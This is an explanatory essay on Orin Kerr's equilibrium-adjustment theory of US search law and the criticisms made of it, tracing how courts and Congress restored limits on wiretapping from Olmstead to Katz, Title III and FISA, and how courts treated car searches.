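# How courts restore limits on state power after new technology, and what that record suggests for frontier AI

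## The theory that courts restore a balance of power

Equilibrium-adjustment is the practice by which courts tighten the legal limits on the state when a new technology makes it much easier for the state to watch and prosecute people, and loosen them when a new technology makes it much harder. The American legal scholar Orin Kerr named the practice in 2011, in a study of US law on police searches. Judges have had to apply that law to the telephone, the car, the thermal camera and the smartphone. How they did it, and how long they took, bears on whether court rulings could also limit a state that uses frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

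*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) sets out to explain why the law on police searches contains many distinctions that look random. One example is a distinction that few telephone users would draw. American police need a warrant, which is a judge's written permission to search, to listen to a suspect's calls. They need no warrant to get only a list of the numbers the suspect dials, because the constitutional limit on searches does not cover that list.

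Kerr's explanation starts from life before the telephone, when two conspirators had to travel to meet. Any officer could follow them down the street and note who met whom and for how long, but needed a warrant to hear what they said inside a private house. The telephone let them talk without travelling, which hid their contact from the officer on the street, but it also gave the police a new way to listen in. If the police may see the numbers dialled but need a warrant to hear the words, they can learn roughly what they could before, under roughly the same limits. The US Supreme Court required a warrant for the words in *Katz v. United States* (1967) and let the police collect the numbers without one in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Kerr argues that together these rulings kept an old balance in place.

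### Searches, warrants and the road to the Supreme Court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and sets conditions for warrants. "Search" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Since *Katz*, courts have asked whether the government violated a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy". If it did not, there was no search, and the Fourth Amendment does not stop the police from doing the same thing to anyone, with or without a reason. Much litigation is therefore about whether the government's conduct counts as a search.

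The Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable, and searching a home ordinarily requires a warrant. To get one, an officer must show a judge probable cause, meaning specific grounds to believe that evidence of a crime is in the place to be searched. The warrant must name the place and the things the officer will look for. The amendment bans "general" warrants, which would let officers search wherever they liked. Some searches are reasonable without a warrant. For example, police may search a car on probable cause alone.

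Courts enforce these limits mainly through the exclusionary rule, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of a criminal trial. The Supreme Court extended the rule to state courts in 1961. The rule is also how new police tools usually come before a judge. Prosecutors offer the evidence, the defendant asks the court to suppress it, and the judge decides whether the police acted lawfully. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, those decisions then define what the amendment means. The losing side can go to an appeals court, whose rulings bind the trial courts below it. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and a common reason to take one is that appeals courts have disagreed. GPS tracking reached the Court this way. One appeals court held in 2007 that police could put a tracker on a single suspect's car under the old rules for radio beepers.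 Another held in 2010 that a month of such tracking was a search. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2011 and ruled in 2012.

A dispute reaches the courts this way only if prosecutors charge somebody and rely on the evidence. Randal Reid's case never did. Facial recognition software wrongly matched Reid to a purse thief in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The detective who applied for the arrest warrant cited "a credible source" and did not mention the software, and Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail before the police saw their mistake. The law professor Matthew Tokson cites the case in a 2026 review of Kerr's work to argue that Fourth Amendment cases typically begin with a guilty defendant's motion to suppress, so judges mostly see technology that worked.

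Even a defendant who wins the argument in court may gain nothing. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit unlawfully obtained evidence when the police reasonably relied on a warrant (since 1984) or on binding precedent that a higher court later overturned (since *Davis v. United States* in 2011). Kerr argued *Davis* before the Supreme Court and lost, 7–2. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he has since said that many defence lawyers now see no point in raising novel arguments because their clients stay convicted either way.

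### Year Zero

To show how technology disturbs the law, Kerr imagines a world without tools, which he calls Year Zero. It has no cars, guns, telephones or fingerprint records. Criminals have to act in person and by hand, and so do the police, who can watch people in public, question them, enter houses by force and make arrests. Kerr concedes that no such time existed, since tools are older than criminal law. He uses the fiction because the rules for these acts have barely changed since the eighteenth century. Officers may watch and question anyone in public. They need probable cause to arrest, and ordinarily a warrant to search a home. These rules determine how much power the police have, and Kerr claims only that this balance is stable, not that it is right.

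When technology changes the facts, an old rule generally gives the police more or less power than it did before. A flashlight lets an officer see into places that darkness used to hide. If the law treats that as ordinary looking, the state gains power without any change in the rules. The Supreme Court heard challenges to such lights in 1927 and 1983 and sided with the police both times. The telephone, by contrast, reduces police power when conspirators use it.

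Kerr's central claim is that judges who see a large shift of this kind choose the rule that returns police power to about its earlier level, which he calls the baseline. They strengthen protection against the police when the state has gained power, because they fear a police state, and weaken it when the state has lost power, because they fear the law will become unenforceable. He does not expect them to react to small changes, or to new facts that affect only a few cases.

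A change in crime or social habits, like a new technology, can upset the balance and lead courts to adjust. Kerr sorts the possibilities into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Kerr's main examples | How the courts responded |
|---|---|---|
| The government gets a new tool | Thermal imagers, radio beepers, GPS trackers | Tightened: police need a warrant to learn by device what is happening inside a home |
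| Criminals get a new tool | The car | Loosened: police may search a car without a warrant |
| New crimes and practices appear | White-collar crime | Loosened: prosecutors may demand business records without probable cause |
| Both sides use the same new tool | The telephone | Split: a warrant for the words, none for the numbers dialled |
| Nothing relevant changes | Entry into homes, undercover agents, arrests | Kept the old rules |
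| Each side counters the other | Fences and walls, police aircraft | Kept police power level: a high fence does not stop officers from looking down from public airspace |

The car shows how an adjustment in the state's favour works. Before cars, a smuggler had to carry goods in a sack or on a slow wagon, more or less in the open. By the end of the 1920s about four in five American families owned a car, and bootleggers could lock liquor in the trunk and drive for hours in a car that looked like any other. Judges of the time wrote openly that requiring warrants to search cars would make the ban on alcohol impossible to enforce. Kerr finds the official reasons the Supreme Court has since given for protecting cars less circular or feeble, and he thinks the real reason is adjustment.

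Kerr argues that judges can restore the balance without rewriting the Fourth Amendment because the doctrine has two layers. The upper layer consists of broad definitions, such as the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which the Supreme Court has never defined precisely. One sceptic has joked that a court consulting society's expectations is "looking in a mirror". The lower layer consists of hundreds of specific rules, such as the rule that a drug-sniffing dog's sniff is not a search. The definitions are loose enough to permit many specific rules, and judges choose among them by asking which one restores the balance.

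Kerr says that in search law, judges always try to restore the earlier balance of power. American judges usually update constitutional law differently. When trains, telephones and the internet tied the national economy together, the courts let Congress's power over interstate commerce grow to match, and no justice proposed restoring the old division between federal and state power.

Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the balance, and he takes no position on whether or when they succeed. He also exempts whole areas of law. One is "special needs" and administrative searches, where judges weigh present-day interests without looking to any baseline. Another is remedies, meaning what a court does for a person whose rights the police have violated, which he writes have grown and shrunk for other reasons. So a court could fully restore a right while reducing what a defendant gets for its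 breach, and Kerr's theory would cover only the restoration.

### What courts do, and what they should do

When Kerr announced the article on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he said that the theory explained a great deal of past case law and also set out how courts should handle new technologies. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other.

Kerr's evidence for the descriptive claim varies in strength. The best is what judges have written. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), on thermal imagers, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court's rule would preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Elsewhere Kerr relies on briefs, lower-court opinions and the justices' private letters. In a few areas his only evidence is that the doctrine fits the theory. This last kind is weak, because a clever reader can find a balance in almost any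 set of rules.

His argument that courts *should* adjust rests partly on fidelity to the Constitution. Under most theories of constitutional interpretation, the amendment strikes some balance, and that balance has little value if every invention can upset it. His other reasons are practical. Judges know little about how a new police rule will work, but they know how the old one worked and can reason from it, as a person who was comfortable in a light jacket by day picks a heavier one when the temperature drops. Adjustment also keeps the law stable when the facts have not changed.

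Finally, a shared aim helps nine justices produce a coherent body of law. Kerr illustrates this with an imaginary court in which three justices always follow the nearest precedent, two give every new technology the strongest protection, two give it the weakest, and two weigh each case afresh. He calculates that this court would require warrants for car searches by 5–4 and, by 7–2, put no limits on GPS trackers or thermal imagers used from public places. The police would lose power over cars, which help criminals, and gain power from trackers and imagers, which help the police. Kerr adds that courts should usually wait until a technology has settled before they rule.

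Kerr's descriptive claim may have become truer since he made it, because judges who have read that their predecessors restored the balance of power may set out to do the same. His 2025 book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, cites 2014 and 2018 rulings on phones as proof that adjustment is now the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", as quoted by Stanford Law School. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, notes in her review of the book, *Fourth Amendment Equilibrium Adjustment in an Age of Technological Upheaval*, that judges have cited more than half of Kerr's eighty-odd articles and that Supreme Court decisions have cited eight.

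### Originalism in disguise?

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attacked both claims within weeks. In *An Original Take on Originalism*, Slobogin (2011) argued that a theory which looks back to an earlier time is a form of originalism, the view that judges should apply the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. If so, Kerr's theory shares originalism's familiar problems. The historical record is thin; for example, Kerr himself admits that nobody clearly knows the eighteenth-century rules for stopping wagons. Many modern practices, such as drug tests in schools or checkpoints at airports, have no eighteenth-century counterpart. Values also change, and people who have seen the police states of the twentieth century may fear mass data collection more than the colonists could have.

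Slobogin also found that several rulings did not fit the theory. In the eighteenth century, heat came from fires, whose smoke anyone could see from the road, so a Court that wanted to copy colonial conditions should have allowed thermal imaging of a house. Other rulings allowed surveillance that the theory would restrict. A colonial constable could follow a suspect for a while, but only a superhuman constable, or several hundred ordinary ones, could have gathered what trackers and dialled-number records give the police. The rule that people lose protection for records their bank holds does not fit either, because nobody kept records of most transactions in the eighteenth century.

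Kerr answered in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) that the baseline is any time before the technology in question, and need not be 1791, the year the Fourth Amendment took effect. He wrote that Year Zero was only a device for showing past adjustments. He also pointed out that several of the best-known opinions making such adjustments came from justices who are not considered originalists, and that Justice Hugo Black had attacked *Katz* on originalist grounds, as a rewriting of the amendment.

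He also had a recent example in the 2012 GPS case, *United States v. Jones*, in which all nine justices found that a search had occurred but gave their reasons in three opinions. Scalia, writing for the majority, aimed to preserve the level of privacy people had in 1791. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, used a later baseline, the "pre-computer age", when following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia but wrote separately that older rules are poorly suited to the digital age.

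This refutes the charge of originalism. *Jones* is good evidence that judges with opposed philosophies reason the way Kerr describes. Much of the argument from smoke and wagons also fails, because it assumes a baseline of 1791.

Slobogin had complained that the baseline can shift from one judge to the next, and Kerr's reply amounts to saying that it can and that this is acceptable. But a judge who measures from 1791 and a judge who measures from 1980 may grant the same suspect quite different protection, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Slobogin had noted before the *Jones* ruling that the theory could accommodate either outcome, and Kerr agreed that it "frames the debate" without settling hard cases. He doubts that any theory could do more when generalist judges decide thousands of cases over many decades.

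Slobogin's objection about bank and phone records also survives. Whatever the starting year, easy access to a complete list of a person's contacts or payments gives the state much more power. Kerr can reply that the numbers a single suspect dials resemble that suspect's walk through town, and that courts will adjust when the scale changes. Courts have sometimes done so, but until they do, an observer cannot tell whether a court will correct the imbalance later or has accepted it.

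### A theory that fits every outcome

Tokson, who teaches at the University of Utah, pressed this point against Kerr's 2025 book. In it, Kerr argues that courts should apply physical-world rules to the digital world by analogy where they can, and adjust them only where the technology has had a "transformative" effect. In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, published in the *Michigan Law Review*, Tokson (2026) calls this "virtually unfalsifiable" as a description of what courts do, because applying the old rule to a new technology counts as analogy and making a new rule counts as adjustment, so any decision fits.

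Kerr's book presents *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) as a leading example of adjustment. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covers phone companies' records of where a customer's phone has been. Kerr grants that police could not once have followed a person around the clock for years, and that phone records make this easy. Yet he thinks the Court got the case wrong, because the location data were not precise enough to justify a new rule. Tokson observes that the book does not say how precise they would have to be. Kerr also maintained that police need no warrant to ask a company which phones were near a crime. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that getting such location records is a search, as the blog Don't Let It Go (2026) reported the next day. Kerr, who knows the theory best, has therefore disagreed with the Court in two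 of the most important cases about phone location.

Analogies are just as flexible. Kerr compares a company that sells customers' location data to a roommate, who can let the police into a shared flat. Tokson thinks the company is more like a landlord, who generally cannot let the police into a tenant's flat. Both comparisons are reasonable, and whether police can legally buy the data without a warrant may depend on which one a judge prefers.

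The criticism is strongest for data held by internet companies. Tokson finds the method persuasive for devices in police possession. For example, when officers search a computer under a warrant, Kerr would let them look through the whole drive for evidence of the crime the warrant names but bar prosecutors from using anything else the officers find. That roughly reproduces the effect of a limited house search. It is possible because the old rule's purpose is clear and the main change is the size of the space being searched. Records of web logins, car rides or app use have no such close predecessor, and Tokson thinks the method tends to give them too little privacy.

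Tokson does not accuse Kerr of bending the theory to suit the police. In a shorter review, *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy* (2026), he praises Kerr's consistency and gives an example where it leads Kerr to protect people more than Tokson would. Kerr holds that police "seize" data whenever they copy it, so telling Facebook to preserve a copy of a suspect's account already counts as a seizure. Tokson thinks copying data is more like taking a photograph, which takes nothing away from the owner.

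Tokson's own proposal is no firmer. He would have courts weigh privacy directly against the needs of law enforcement, or ask what a form of surveillance would do to people's freedom if the state used it everywhere. He claims only that this offers "no less constraint" than Kerr's method. Indeterminacy is therefore a weakness of the whole field and a poor reason to prefer one theory to another, but it is still a serious weakness in a theory meant to tell judges what to do. Kerr's theory survives as a modest description of what judges do. When American judges think that technology has greatly changed what the police can do, many of them say so and try to undo some of the change. The theory cannot predict which changes they will notice, how far back they will look for a baseline, or when they will act.

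### Two measures of delay

The last of these, at least, can be measured from dates. Time to first ruling is the number of years from the state's first known use of a technology to the first ruling on it by the country's top court. Time to correction is the number of years from that first use to the ruling or statute that restored a limit, if one came.

The time to a first ruling and the time to correction can differ by decades. In 1928, in *Olmstead v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled on wiretapping for the first time and held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover it. The Court reversed itself thirty-nine years later in *Katz*. The time to correction is longer than thirty-nine years because it is counted from when officers began tapping telephones rather than from *Olmstead*. In *Kyllo*, the Court's first ruling on thermal imagers was also the correction, so the two measures are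 equal.

Time to first ruling and time to correction both start from the earliest known use of a tool, so the true delay may be longer when an agency keeps the tool secret. Courts can restore power to the state as well as limit it, but time to correction covers only rulings that restore limits. The 1925 ruling that let police search cars without a warrant restored power to the state, so it has a time to first ruling but no time to correction. The date of a correction does not show how much it repaired, because the good-faith exception allows a court to restore a limit while the person who fought for it stays in prison.

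## Telephone wiretapping, 1928 to 1967

Detectives in New York City began secretly tapping telephones in 1895, according to the historian Thomas Jepsen (2023). No law then governed evidence from wiretaps, and the telephone company helped the police listen to any line they chose. By 1916 the police were tapping hundreds of phones a year, partly to suppress labour activism, according to The New Republic's review of Brian Hochman's history of wiretapping.

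The public learned of this in 1916 through Father William Farrell, a priest who had written anonymous pamphlets against the city's inspection of Catholic orphanages and suspected that detectives were listening to his calls. He and a superior invented plots over the telephone, and investigators soon asked about them. A grand jury fell one vote short of indicting the mayor. The police commissioner avoided prosecution through a reading of a state law that let police tap phones to investigate crime. The mayor lost the 1917 election, which Jepsen attributes largely to the scandal.

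Federal wiretapping policy was inconsistent. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), from a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, traces it through Justice Department files. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone barred the department's agents from wiretapping, which he considered unethical. The ban did not cover Prohibition agents, who worked for the Treasury and tapped phones extensively.

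### Olmstead

One of their targets was Roy Olmstead, who ran a liquor-smuggling business in Seattle with at least fifty workers, two seagoing ships and sales of more than $2 million a year. Customers ordered by telephone. The agents hired a lineman, who tapped eight lines in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses. He never entered a suspect's home or office. Agents listened for nearly five months and typed 775 pages of notes. Kerr counts this as the first reported criminal case in which federal agents gathered evidence by wiretap. In 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone, and some scholars think the Supreme Court ruled too early.

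In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the government conceded that if its wiretapping was a search, it was an unreasonable one, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether it was a search. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a majority of five, held that it was not. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", which Taft took to mean material things, and the agents had used only their hearing. The Court already protected sealed letters in the mail, but Taft did not extend that rule to telephone calls because the government ran the postal service and took no such care of telephone messages. He reasoned that a person who installs a telephone means to send his voice outside the house, along wires that are no more part of the house than the highways are. He added that Congress could bar intercepted calls from federal trials.

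Four justices dissented. Louis Brandeis argued that when the amendment was adopted, a government could get at a person's secrets only by force, and that science had since given it quieter means. A tap also catches everyone who calls the tapped line, whatever they talk about. Compared with wiretapping, he wrote, the general warrants of the colonial era were "puny instruments of tyranny". He expected worse to come, including ways to reproduce papers in court without taking them from their drawers, and perhaps ways to explore thoughts a person had never expressed. Brandeis also pointed out that the Court had long ago stopped reading the amendment literally. The Court had applied it to papers that a visitor quietly took from an office, though nobody would ordinarily call that a search.

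Brandeis had another objection that did not depend on the Constitution. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, so the agents had broken the law to get their evidence. He listed twenty-five other states with laws against intercepting messages. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that a court should not accept the evidence, and thought it a lesser evil for some criminals to escape than for the government to play "an ignoble part." Stone, who had by then joined the Court, also dissented.

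The telephone companies also filed a brief, warning that making wiretapping a crime would achieve little if courts still accepted the evidence. Over the next four decades, courts instead rejected the evidence, but agents went on tapping.

### Section 605 and the word "and"

*Olmstead* left federal agents free to tap phones, and the Justice Department soon relaxed its own ban. The Bureau of Prohibition moved into the department in 1930, and Attorney General William Mitchell did not want one bureau to tap phones while another could not. From 1931, both bureaus could do so in major cases with a senior official's approval.

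In 1934, Section 605 of the Communications Act made it a crime for "any person" to intercept a wire or radio message and divulge its contents. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), nine years after *Olmstead*, the Supreme Court held that "any person" included federal agents and that courts could not admit what those agents overheard. In a second *Nardone* ruling two years later, it also excluded evidence that agents had found by following leads from a wiretap. Federal prosecutors could no longer use wiretaps in court, although the Constitution still permitted them under *Olmstead*.

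The Justice Department escaped most of the effect by arguing that the crime was to intercept *and* divulge. On this reading, an agent who reported a call to a superior had divulged nothing, because the information stayed inside the federal government. Attorney General Robert Jackson told a congressman in 1941 that anyone could tap a line and act on what he heard "with no risk of penalty", provided he did not divulge or publish it. Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, said he would keep to this reading until the courts decided otherwise. The courts had few chances to rule on it, because prosecutors could no longer offer the results of wiretaps as evidence.

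Jackson had banned FBI wiretapping in March 1940, but President Franklin Roosevelt reversed him about two months later. Roosevelt wrote that the Court was right about ordinary crime but had never meant its ruling to cover the defence of the nation. He let the attorney general approve taps on people suspected of "subversive activities", and asked that investigators keep them to a minimum and limit them to foreigners as far as possible.

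That restraint disappeared in 1946, when Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to renew the order and quoted it without the sentence about minimum use and foreigners. Clark also added a new category, cases "vitally affecting the domestic security". Truman approved. A White House aide discovered the omission in 1950, and staff drafted an order to restore the original terms, but nobody issued it. Clark's wording governed FBI wiretaps until 1965.

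The *Nardone* rulings did little to restrain the FBI, which ran 519 wiretaps and 186 hidden microphones in 1945, according to the Church Committee. The annual totals somewhat overstate the number of targets, since the FBI counted a tap again if it stopped and restarted it, but they greatly understate the number of people overheard.

In 1954, Attorney General Herbert Brownell wanted a law that would make national-security wiretaps admissible in court without a judge's approval. The House of Representatives amended the bill to require a warrant, the Justice Department then withheld its support, and the Senate never formally considered it. In *Benanti v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court extended the 1934 act to state and local police. An essay in Post45, a journal of postwar American culture, describes police forces scrambling to adapt.

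### Microphones and walls

Section 605 did not cover hidden microphones, or "bugs", which pick up speech without touching a telephone line. The only limit on them was the Fourth Amendment as Taft had read it. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court allowed agents to use a listening device that did not physically enter the suspect's premises. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), it found a violation where the device had penetrated the premises. The Court said that the amendment covers spoken words and does not depend on the technical law of trespass, but it declined to reconsider *Goldman*. Until 1967, Fourth Amendment protection for a conversation could therefore depend on whether the listening device physically entered the premises.

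The FBI found even this limit too tight. In 1952 Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that he could not authorise microphones that had to be planted by trespass. Two years later, in *Irvine v. California*, the justices condemned city police who had put a microphone in a bedroom to investigate gambling. Attorney General Herbert Brownell responded by loosening the rule. He let the FBI plant microphones by trespass whenever the national interest required it, even in a bedroom if the information was important enough, and cited no legal authority.

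Brownell also did not require the attorney general to approve each microphone, as the attorney general had to for each wiretap, so an agent who expected a wiretap request to be refused could often plant a bug instead. By 1961 the FBI was bugging organised-crime figures as well as suspected spies. The department did not put microphones under the same approval rule as wiretaps until 1965.

### Katz

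Charles Katz placed bets by telephone from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, using a public booth at about the same time each morning. FBI agents fixed a recorder to the outside of the booth, switched it on only when he was expected, and made six recordings of about three minutes each. When they picked up someone else's voice by accident, they did not listen. A court of appeals upheld Katz's conviction because the agents had never entered the booth.

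In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed Katz's conviction by a vote of seven to one. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", so it did not matter whether the listening device went through the wall of the phone booth. Anyone could see Katz through the glass, but he had shut out "the uninvited ear". Kerr observes that Stewart used a single sentence to explain why a caller may count on privacy. Stewart wrote that a narrower reading would ignore the vital role that the public telephone had come to play in private communication.

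As a fallback, the government argued that its agents had relied on *Olmstead* and *Goldman*, which were then the law, and had behaved so carefully that a judge would surely have approved. Stewart accepted that a judge could have authorised exactly this recording. But the agents had set their own limits, and nobody had made them show probable cause to a neutral judge beforehand, observe limits in a court order, or report afterwards what they had taken. The Court reversed Katz's conviction, though it would probably have stood under the good-faith exception as it has applied since *Davis*.

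The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test comes from a concurring opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan, who asked whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society would accept that expectation as reasonable. Harlan called the rule in *Goldman* "bad physics as well as bad law". Justice Hugo Black, the lone dissenter, thought eavesdropping was neither a search nor a seizure. Six months earlier, in *Berger v. New York*, the Court had struck down a state law that let judges approve wiretaps, and Black had thought the decision made any such law nearly impossible to write. He credited the majority with clearing up that difficulty, since Stewart's description of a valid order gave legislators a model.

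### Title III

Congress used it within six months. Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 covers wiretaps and hidden microphones alike. It allows federal agents, and state police where state law permits, to use them in criminal investigations under a court order. The main requirements were these:

- The attorney general or a designated assistant must approve a federal application before it goes to a judge.
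- The crime must be on a list in the statute.
- The judge must find probable cause that a particular person is committing that crime, and that the tap will capture conversations about it.
- Ordinary methods of investigation must have failed, or must look too dangerous or unlikely to work.
- An order lasts no longer than necessary and at most thirty days, and an extension needs a new application.
- Agents must keep the interception of irrelevant conversations to a minimum.
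- A judge seals the recordings, and the people named in the order ordinarily receive notice within ninety days of its end.

Courts must exclude evidence obtained in violation of the central rules. Illegal tapping is a crime, and victims can sue. Officers must also try other methods first, which a judge does not require before signing a warrant to search a house.

The statute also requires the court system to publish yearly counts. Federal orders rose from 33 in 1969 to 285 in 1971 and fell to 108 in 1975, according to court figures in a U.S. House hearing record. These figures exclude state police and intelligence work.

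Some historians regard the 1968 act as an expansion of state power. The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, another review of Hochman's book, argues that Congress laid the foundations of the present surveillance state by writing police wiretapping into law. Whether the act expanded state power again depends on the baseline. Title III comes close to the rule that applied before telephones. Between 1937 and 1968, however, federal prosecutors could not use a wiretap in court at all, so the critics are right that Congress gave them a new power over evidence. But those years are a poor baseline for privacy, because the FBI could run more than five hundred taps in a year without asking a judge.

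### Warrantless taps in the name of security

Neither *Katz* nor Title III settled whether national security wiretaps required a warrant. Stewart set the question aside in a footnote. Justice Byron White wrote separately that no warrant was needed if the president or attorney general had approved the tap. Justice William Douglas replied that those officials prosecute spies and may be targets of subversion, so they cannot also act as neutral judges. In section 2511(3) of the 1968 act, Congress stated that nothing in the act limited the president's constitutional power to protect the country, but it did not define that power.

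The worst documented abuses occurred during this gap. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King Jr. five times between 1963 and 1965 and bugged him fifteen times between January 1964 and October 1965. Its memoranda show that it planted some of the microphones in his hotel rooms to collect personal information. In 1961 it bugged a congressman's hotel room during an inquiry into sugar lobbying, and the next year it tapped ten lines at a Washington law firm to hear one lawyer. It also watched at least six journalists between 1961 and 1972, each time ostensibly to find the source of a leak.

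These practices continued after *Katz*. In November 1969 Attorney General John Mitchell approved taps on three groups that were organising a march against the Vietnam War. In its request for the first tap, the FBI argued that a large crowd might turn violent, but did not claim that the group planned violence. In 1970 Mitchell approved a tap on a student organisation. The FBI later justified renewing it by citing the number of people it had identified as in touch with the group, which reached 1,428 after six months.

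Between 1969 and 1971 the Nixon White House had the FBI tap seventeen officials and reporters to find the source of leaks. Two of the officials were domestic policy advisers who apparently had no access to secret foreign-policy papers. Another tap was on Morton Halperin of the National Security Council staff. After two months a senior FBI official reported that it had produced nothing significant about the leak. The tap continued for another nineteen months, and by the end Halperin was advising Senator Edmund Muskie, then the leading Democratic contender for the presidency.

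*Olmstead* was only partly to blame for all this. Had Brandeis won in 1928, presidents could still have claimed a national security exception, as they did after *Katz*. The delay in settling that exception did more harm than the delay in overruling *Olmstead*. The rule against using wiretap evidence in court gave these people little help, because the FBI wanted intelligence or political information and seldom planned a prosecution.

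Political pressure restricted some federal eavesdropping before the courts did. Until the mid-1960s Hoover allowed about eighty warrantless taps and bugs at a time. When a Senate subcommittee began to investigate federal eavesdropping in 1965, he halved the number. That year President Lyndon Johnson also barred federal wiretaps except for national security, two years before the Court required warrants in criminal cases.

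### Keith and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the president could not authorise warrantless security surveillance of a domestic organisation with no foreign connection. The case arose from a prosecution and is known as *Keith*, after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The justices left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. The Justice Department then confined warrantless taps to people with a "significant connection" to a foreign power.

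On the questions that remained, two federal appeals courts let the president approve warrantless surveillance of foreign agents, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. In 1975 another appeals court required a warrant to wiretap the Jewish Defense League, a domestic group whose activities were aimed at a foreign government. Attorney General Levi (1975) responded that the Justice Department's practice already matched that ruling. The FBI still ran 121 warrantless wiretaps and 24 microphones in the first ten months of that year.

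Levi (1976), in *H.R. 12750 -- Electronic Surveillance*, urged a House subcommittee to require court orders for foreign intelligence taps as well. That August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1976* (1976) recommended a similar bill, under which one of seven specially chosen judges would have to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Congress enacted a version of it in 1978 as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA. The act created a special court that sits in secret, repealed section 2511(3), and made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the only lawful basis for wiretaps inside the country. It left surveillance of Americans abroad largely uncovered.

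### Thirty-three years and seventy-two

Counting from 1895, the first ruling came after thirty-three years and the correction, in *Katz*, after seventy-two. Other steps came before and after *Katz*.

| Year | Step | Source | Years since 1895 | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | *Olmstead* | Court | 33 | All wiretapping, as far as the Constitution was concerned |
| 1934 | Section 605 | Congress | 39 | Microphones; tapping without disclosure, as the Justice Department read it |
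| 1937 | First *Nardone* ruling | Court | 42 | Wiretaps for intelligence |
| 1967 | *Katz* | Court | 72 | National security |
| 1968 | Title III | Congress | 73 | National security |
| 1972 | *Keith* | Court | 77 | Foreign powers and their agents |
| 1978 | FISA | Congress | 83 | Most surveillance abroad |

New York's detectives are an awkward starting point for measuring the courts' delay, because the Supreme Court did not apply the Fourth Amendment to state and local police until 1949. If the count starts with the Prohibition agents of the 1920s, the first ruling took less than a decade and the correction took 39 to 47 years.

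Congress acted first, passing section 605 six years after *Olmstead*, and the Court gave the statute most of its force by excluding wiretap evidence. Congress then knew for decades how the Justice Department was reading section 605 and did not change the wording. The Court established the decisive principle, in both *Katz* and *Keith*, that agents need a judge's approval before they listen. Congress wrote the procedures, time limits, penalties and requirements for public counts of wiretaps. It also wrote the approval rule for foreign intelligence, since the Supreme Court had never ruled on that question.

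## Cars, thermal imagers and smartphones

The Supreme Court has sometimes adjusted search law much faster than it did for wiretaps. It ruled on cars, thermal imagers and smartphones between three and ten years after the disputed searches. It loosened the rules for cars and tightened them for imagers and phones.

### The car

In September 1921 Fred Cronenwett, a federal Prohibition agent in Grand Rapids, Michigan, agreed undercover to buy three cases of whiskey. The sellers never delivered, but Cronenwett noted their car, an Oldsmobile roadster. A week later he and a colleague saw two of the sellers, George Carroll and John Kiro, driving towards Detroit, a main entry point for smuggled liquor, but lost them halfway. On 15 December the agents met the same car coming back. They stopped it sixteen miles outside Grand Rapids, searched it without a warrant and found 68 bottles of whiskey and gin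 behind the upholstery.

In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), Chief Justice Taft upheld a warrantless search of a car by pointing to old customs laws. Since 1789 Congress had let officers search a ship on suspicion but required a warrant to search a house. A ship, a wagon or a car can leave the district before an officer finds a judge. But Taft wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let agents stop every car on the chance of finding liquor, so they needed probable cause, and they still had to get a warrant where they reasonably could.

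Seven justices agreed, counting one who retired before the ruling. James McReynolds dissented, joined by George Sutherland. A first liquor offence was only a misdemeanour, and officers traditionally needed a warrant to arrest someone for a misdemeanour they had not witnessed. McReynolds wrote that judges could not add to the statute just because Prohibition was difficult to enforce.

Kerr thinks the customs laws were a façade. The government had argued in its brief that the car had disturbed a "proper balance" between public authority and personal liberty. Chief Justice Taft privately agreed, writing to his brother in 1923 that the car did more than any other recent invention to help criminals escape punishment, and that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect". Three years after *Carroll*, in *Olmstead*, Taft considered wiretapping, which had strengthened the police, and left any correction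 to Congress.

### How the exception outgrew its reason

Taft excused officers from getting a warrant because the car might be gone before they had one. Later rulings kept the exception even when the car could not be driven away.

In 1963 police in Pennsylvania stopped a station wagon within an hour of an armed robbery at a petrol station. They arrested the four men inside, drove the car to the police station and searched it without a warrant, finding two revolvers and a glove full of coins under the dashboard. Although the police could have held the car until a judge ruled on a warrant, the Court upheld the search in *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970). Justice Byron White reasoned that officers could have searched the car on the road, and that keeping a car from its owner while waiting for a warrant might intrude as much as searching it at once.

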